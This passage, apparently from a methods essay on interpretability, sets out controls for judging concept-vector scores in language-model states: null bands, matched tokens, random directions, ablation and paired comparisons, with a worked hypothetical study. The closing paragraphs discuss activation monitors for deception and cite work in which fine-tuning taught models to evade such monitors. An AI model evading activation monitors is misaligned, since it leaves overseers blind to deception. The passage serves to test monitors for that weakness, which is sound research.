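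| Centring: subtract the average state from separate text | A shared offset | The result survives | Massive values and scores peculiar to one token | Established |
| Matched tokens: compare full stops with full stops, at similar next-token entropy, then leave punctuation out | More punctuation or more predictable text | The effect appears in most groups | Small groups of tokens | Token class: a few studies. Entropy: proposal |
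| Fixed text, or an outside writer | The choice of words | The score changes on identical text, or the model beats an equally able outsider | How the states change | A few studies |
| Random and reversed feedback | Drift during a conversation | Opposite goals move the score apart, and more than with random scores | Reactions to good or bad scores | A few studies |
| Random directions of the same length | Effects of any large push | The concept direction does more than nearly all of them | Effects of related concepts | Established for steering |
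| Randomised weights: repeat everything in an untrained copy | Effects of the tokens and architecture alone | The effect shrinks or disappears | What the model learned | Established elsewhere, proposal here |
| Held-out data: choose layers and vectors on some concepts and sentences, report on others | Lucky choices | The effect remains | Other kinds of text | Established |
| A second instrument | Faults of one vector or method | Both show the effect | Faults they share | A few studies |
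| A causal test: remove the direction and watch the behaviour | Information that nothing uses | Behaviour changes more than with other directions | Backup copies, if nothing changes | Established |

Trivial strings should follow a prompt that doesn't mention the concept. After an instruction to think about bread, the state at a full stop may represent bread, which makes it a poor control. The highest score also tends to rise as more strings are tried. If 20 strings have independent, normally distributed scores with an average of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest will be about 0.31 on average. The highest score is a fair comparison for an optimised score, since an optimiser would also pick the best string, but the average over the strings is fairer for an unoptimised one.

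A prompt that only mentions the concept could begin "Bread is a common food" and then ask for the copy. This control is needed because mentioning bread could raise the score above its no-mention level even in a transformer with random weights. Attention would probably be spread fairly evenly over earlier tokens, so a little of the "bread" embedding would reach every later position, and a bread vector made in the same model would also contain some of that embedding. In this random model, "think about bread" should raise the score by about as much as a mere mention, so a gap between them would have to come from training.

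Matching tokens matters most when the texts differ. If words score 0.02 and punctuation scores 0.30 in every text, a text with a larger share of punctuation has a higher average, but comparing words with words and punctuation with punctuation gives a difference of zero.

The same idea works as a statistical test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. On the scale used, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.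 For a bread score, a researcher could shuffle the "bread" and "no bread" labels separately within each type of token, such as full stops or nouns.

When the model writes freely, the outside writer needs the same information and about the same resources. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, defines introspection as a process that gives information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, a model with 20 turns of feedback should not get credit for beating an outsider with five.

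Random directions make a good baseline for steering but can be too easy to beat. Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, steered the small model TinyLlama along a direction linked to word frequency, derived from brain recordings of people listening to stories. This shifted the internal score by 0.545 standard deviations, while a random direction shifted it by −0.02. One random direction doesn't show how much random directions vary, so a study should use at least several dozen. Andric repeated the comparison on texts matched for perplexity, and the effect persisted (0.571). Andric treats changes in the text as the main evidence in one passage and the internal score in another. The text is better evidence, since steering raises an internal score directly.

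When random directions are used to read states rather than steer them, their length doesn't affect the cosine, but the way they are drawn does. States vary much more in some directions than in others, and a direction drawn uniformly at random will mostly miss the ones where they vary most. A better baseline is a variant from Korznikov and colleagues that draws random directions with the same covariance as the model's states, estimated from 100,000 tokens.

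A second measure should not share the first one's faults. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues repeated their imagery test with concept vectors made from pictures. The imagined object's score rose for 85% to 93% of concepts at layers 37 to 53, so the effect doesn't depend on the wording used to make the original vectors. But both measures are cosines, so they could share a fault. A written description from a natural language autoencoder is a more independent check.

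To test causally whether a model uses the bread in its states, a researcher can remove the component along the unit-length bread vector ĉ:

h′ = h − (h · ĉ) ĉ

This needs some care in the copying task, because the model could still read the word in the prompt. The researcher could block later tokens from attending to the instruction, let the model continue freely after the copy, and check whether it mentions bread. If it does, and removing the bread component from the copied tokens stops it from doing so, the model was using that component. Removing unrelated concepts should have little effect. This comparison matters because a causal score can also fail to distinguish a useful method from a nearly random one, as Korznikov and colleagues found with causal editing.

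### An invented result

Suppose a researcher tells a model to think about bread while it copies 50 sentences of 14 tokens each, and reports an average cosine of 0.31. The table compares this result with a weaker one from another hypothetical study that uses the same null band for unrelated concepts.

| Measurement | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Score when told to think about bread | 0.31 | 0.26 |
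| Unrelated concepts, same states (average and standard deviation) | 0.22, 0.05 | 0.22, 0.05 |
| Score when the prompt doesn't mention bread | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Best trivial string | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Rise in the bread score | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation of that rise across sentences | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Rise in unrelated concepts (average and standard deviation) | 0.015, 0.01 | 0.005, 0.01 |

In study A, the claim that the states resemble bread more than other concepts has some support. The score is 1.8 standard deviations above the average for unrelated concepts, and if their scores are normally distributed, only about 4% of them would be that high. But the score is still within two standard deviations of the average, a range of 0.12 to 0.32. If the researcher chose the best of 20 independent layers, an absent concept would reach 1.8 standard deviations in at least one of them about half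 the time.

The claim that the instruction put bread into the states fails. The score was already 0.29 without any mention of bread, and it rose by only 0.02 with the instruction. The standard error of that rise is 0.10/√50, or about 0.014, so it could easily be chance. Unrelated concepts also rose by almost as much. Bread was 0.085 above their average before the instruction and 0.09 above it afterwards, so nearly all of its lead comes from the vector or the sentences. A researcher who compared bread only with unrelated concepts would have missed that the lead was there before the instruction.

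A third claim is that a score of 0.31 shows that a model is thinking about bread. This also fails, because a full stop or some other trivial string scores 0.33 after a prompt that doesn't mention bread. A monitor with a threshold of 0.31 would raise a false alarm at that string. Whether the model uses the information about bread in its internal states remains untested.

Study B has a lower score but better evidence. The rise of 0.04 is 4.7 times its standard error and 3.5 standard deviations above the average rise in unrelated concepts. The score is also higher than the best trivial string's, though by only 0.02. If the layer was chosen on other data, the study supports the modest claim that the prompt about bread raised the bread score by about 0.035 more than it raised unrelated scores. To show that the instruction caused this, rather than the word "bread", the researcher would still need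 to test a prompt that only mentions bread.

Scoring each token separately would show where the rise comes from. If only the comma and the full stop had changed, each would have to rise by 0.28 to produce an average rise of 0.04 over 14 tokens. A rise of 0.03 or more at most words would rule out that explanation.

But study B's score of 0.26 is only 0.8 standard deviations above the average for unrelated concepts, so a single run looks ordinary. If a researcher required every result to fall outside the null band, study B would fail and they would miss the effect.

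### When a null band is too strict

This is a serious objection to relying on null bands, and some real effects are even smaller than the one in study B. The largest effect in Baldelli and colleagues' fixed-sentence experiment was 1.8 points, less than a tenth of the standard deviation between typical sentences, so a null band across those sentences would hide it. They detected it by comparing each of 40 sentences with itself under different feedback, with 95% confidence intervals less than one point wide.

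The gain comes from correlation. If scores have a standard deviation of σ in both conditions and a correlation of r between them, their difference has a standard deviation of

σ √(2(1 − r))

With σ = 0.05 and r = 0.95, the standard deviation of the paired differences is about 0.016. The standard error over 50 sentences is 0.0022, so a rise of 0.007 would be about three standard errors from zero.

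Computing the same paired difference for unrelated concepts gives a null range for changes in score, rather than for the scores themselves. Even a small effect on one concept can then be detectable if it falls outside that range.

Paired comparison doesn't make every interpretability method usable. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested whether such methods can find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models, such as a preference for Italian food. It excluded sparse autoencoders from its main results because their noise on prompts unrelated to the quirk left little valid signal, even though the researchers had also tried comparing each model with its ancestor from before the quirk training.

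A null band is still the right test for a monitor, because a monitor has only one run to go on. A score that doesn't stand out from the scores of unrelated concepts in that run is of little use as an alarm, even if lab experiments can show that the effect is real.

### When punctuation matters to the model

Excluding punctuation can discard real information. In the earlier example, where the score rose by 0.10 at each of 2 punctuation marks and by 0.02 at each of 12 words, it cuts the average rise from 0.031 to 0.02, a loss of more than a third. If Kowalski and colleagues are right that a full stop has spare room to represent the concept, excluding punctuation would remove the best place to look for it.

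Researchers also usually build a concept vector from the state at a trivial token, the last one before a chat model's answer, which is usually a colon, a newline or a special marker. They choose that position because the state there holds the information used to produce the answer. It would be odd to rely on such a token when making the bread vector but assume that similar tokens carry no useful information when scoring with it.

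I would treat punctuation as a separate class and report the scores with and without it. If the effect remains without punctuation, it isn't only a punctuation artefact. If it disappears, we still need to test whether the punctuation tokens represent the concept of bread or score high without representing it.

The researcher can answer part of that question with fixed text and unrelated concepts, since an artefact should raise the score at full stops whatever the prompt, or raise the scores of many concepts together. The causal test can answer more of it. The researcher would remove the bread component at the full stops in one run and at the same number of words in another, again blocking the route back to the instruction. If bread disappears from the continuation only in the first run, the full stops were carrying it. If it disappears in neither, other tokens may hold a copy, so the researcher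 should also remove the component from all the copied tokens at once.

### What a study should include

A small study with fixed text can cover the main exploits with little compute. I would start with 50 sentences, 20 concepts and three prompts: one tells the model to think about the concept, one only mentions it, and one leaves it out. The first two prompts need 1,000 runs each, and the third needs only 50 because the same run serves for every concept. Scoring the saved states against 100 unrelated vectors needs no further runs.

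The minimum set would then be:

- centred scores and paired differences for the concept and for unrelated concepts
- a layer chosen on 10 of the concepts and 25 of the sentences, with results from the others
- separate results with and without punctuation
- the best score from about 20 trivial strings after a prompt without the concept

That is enough to claim that an instruction changes the states in a way specific to the concept. If the model writes freely, the study also needs to use an outside writer or score the finished text again in an unsteered model. If the model sees its score, the study also needs to test random and reversed feedback, since Aoki and colleagues found that repeating a neutral sentence could raise a score regardless of the feedback.

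An important claim, such as that a concept score can be trusted to detect deception, also needs tests with randomised weights, a second measure that isn't a cosine, comparisons at matched entropy, and a causal test with its own random and unrelated directions. An independent group should choose the held-out texts, which should include unusual formats such as code, lists and very short answers. For a claim about steering, readers or judges should also rate the finished text, using a composite score that drops if any one part fails.

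The controls should also include deliberate attempts to beat the score. One is a search like Yüksel's over strings that a model could plausibly write. Another is to show a model the monitor's score while it repeats text that the monitor should flag. Baldelli and colleagues tried this with eight models and six monitors, including one for deception. No model learned to lower its score, though one could raise it. But they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning taught models to evade activation monitors. So even if models can't lower a monitor's score using feedback in a conversation, the monitor still needs a test in which training rewards the model for a low score.
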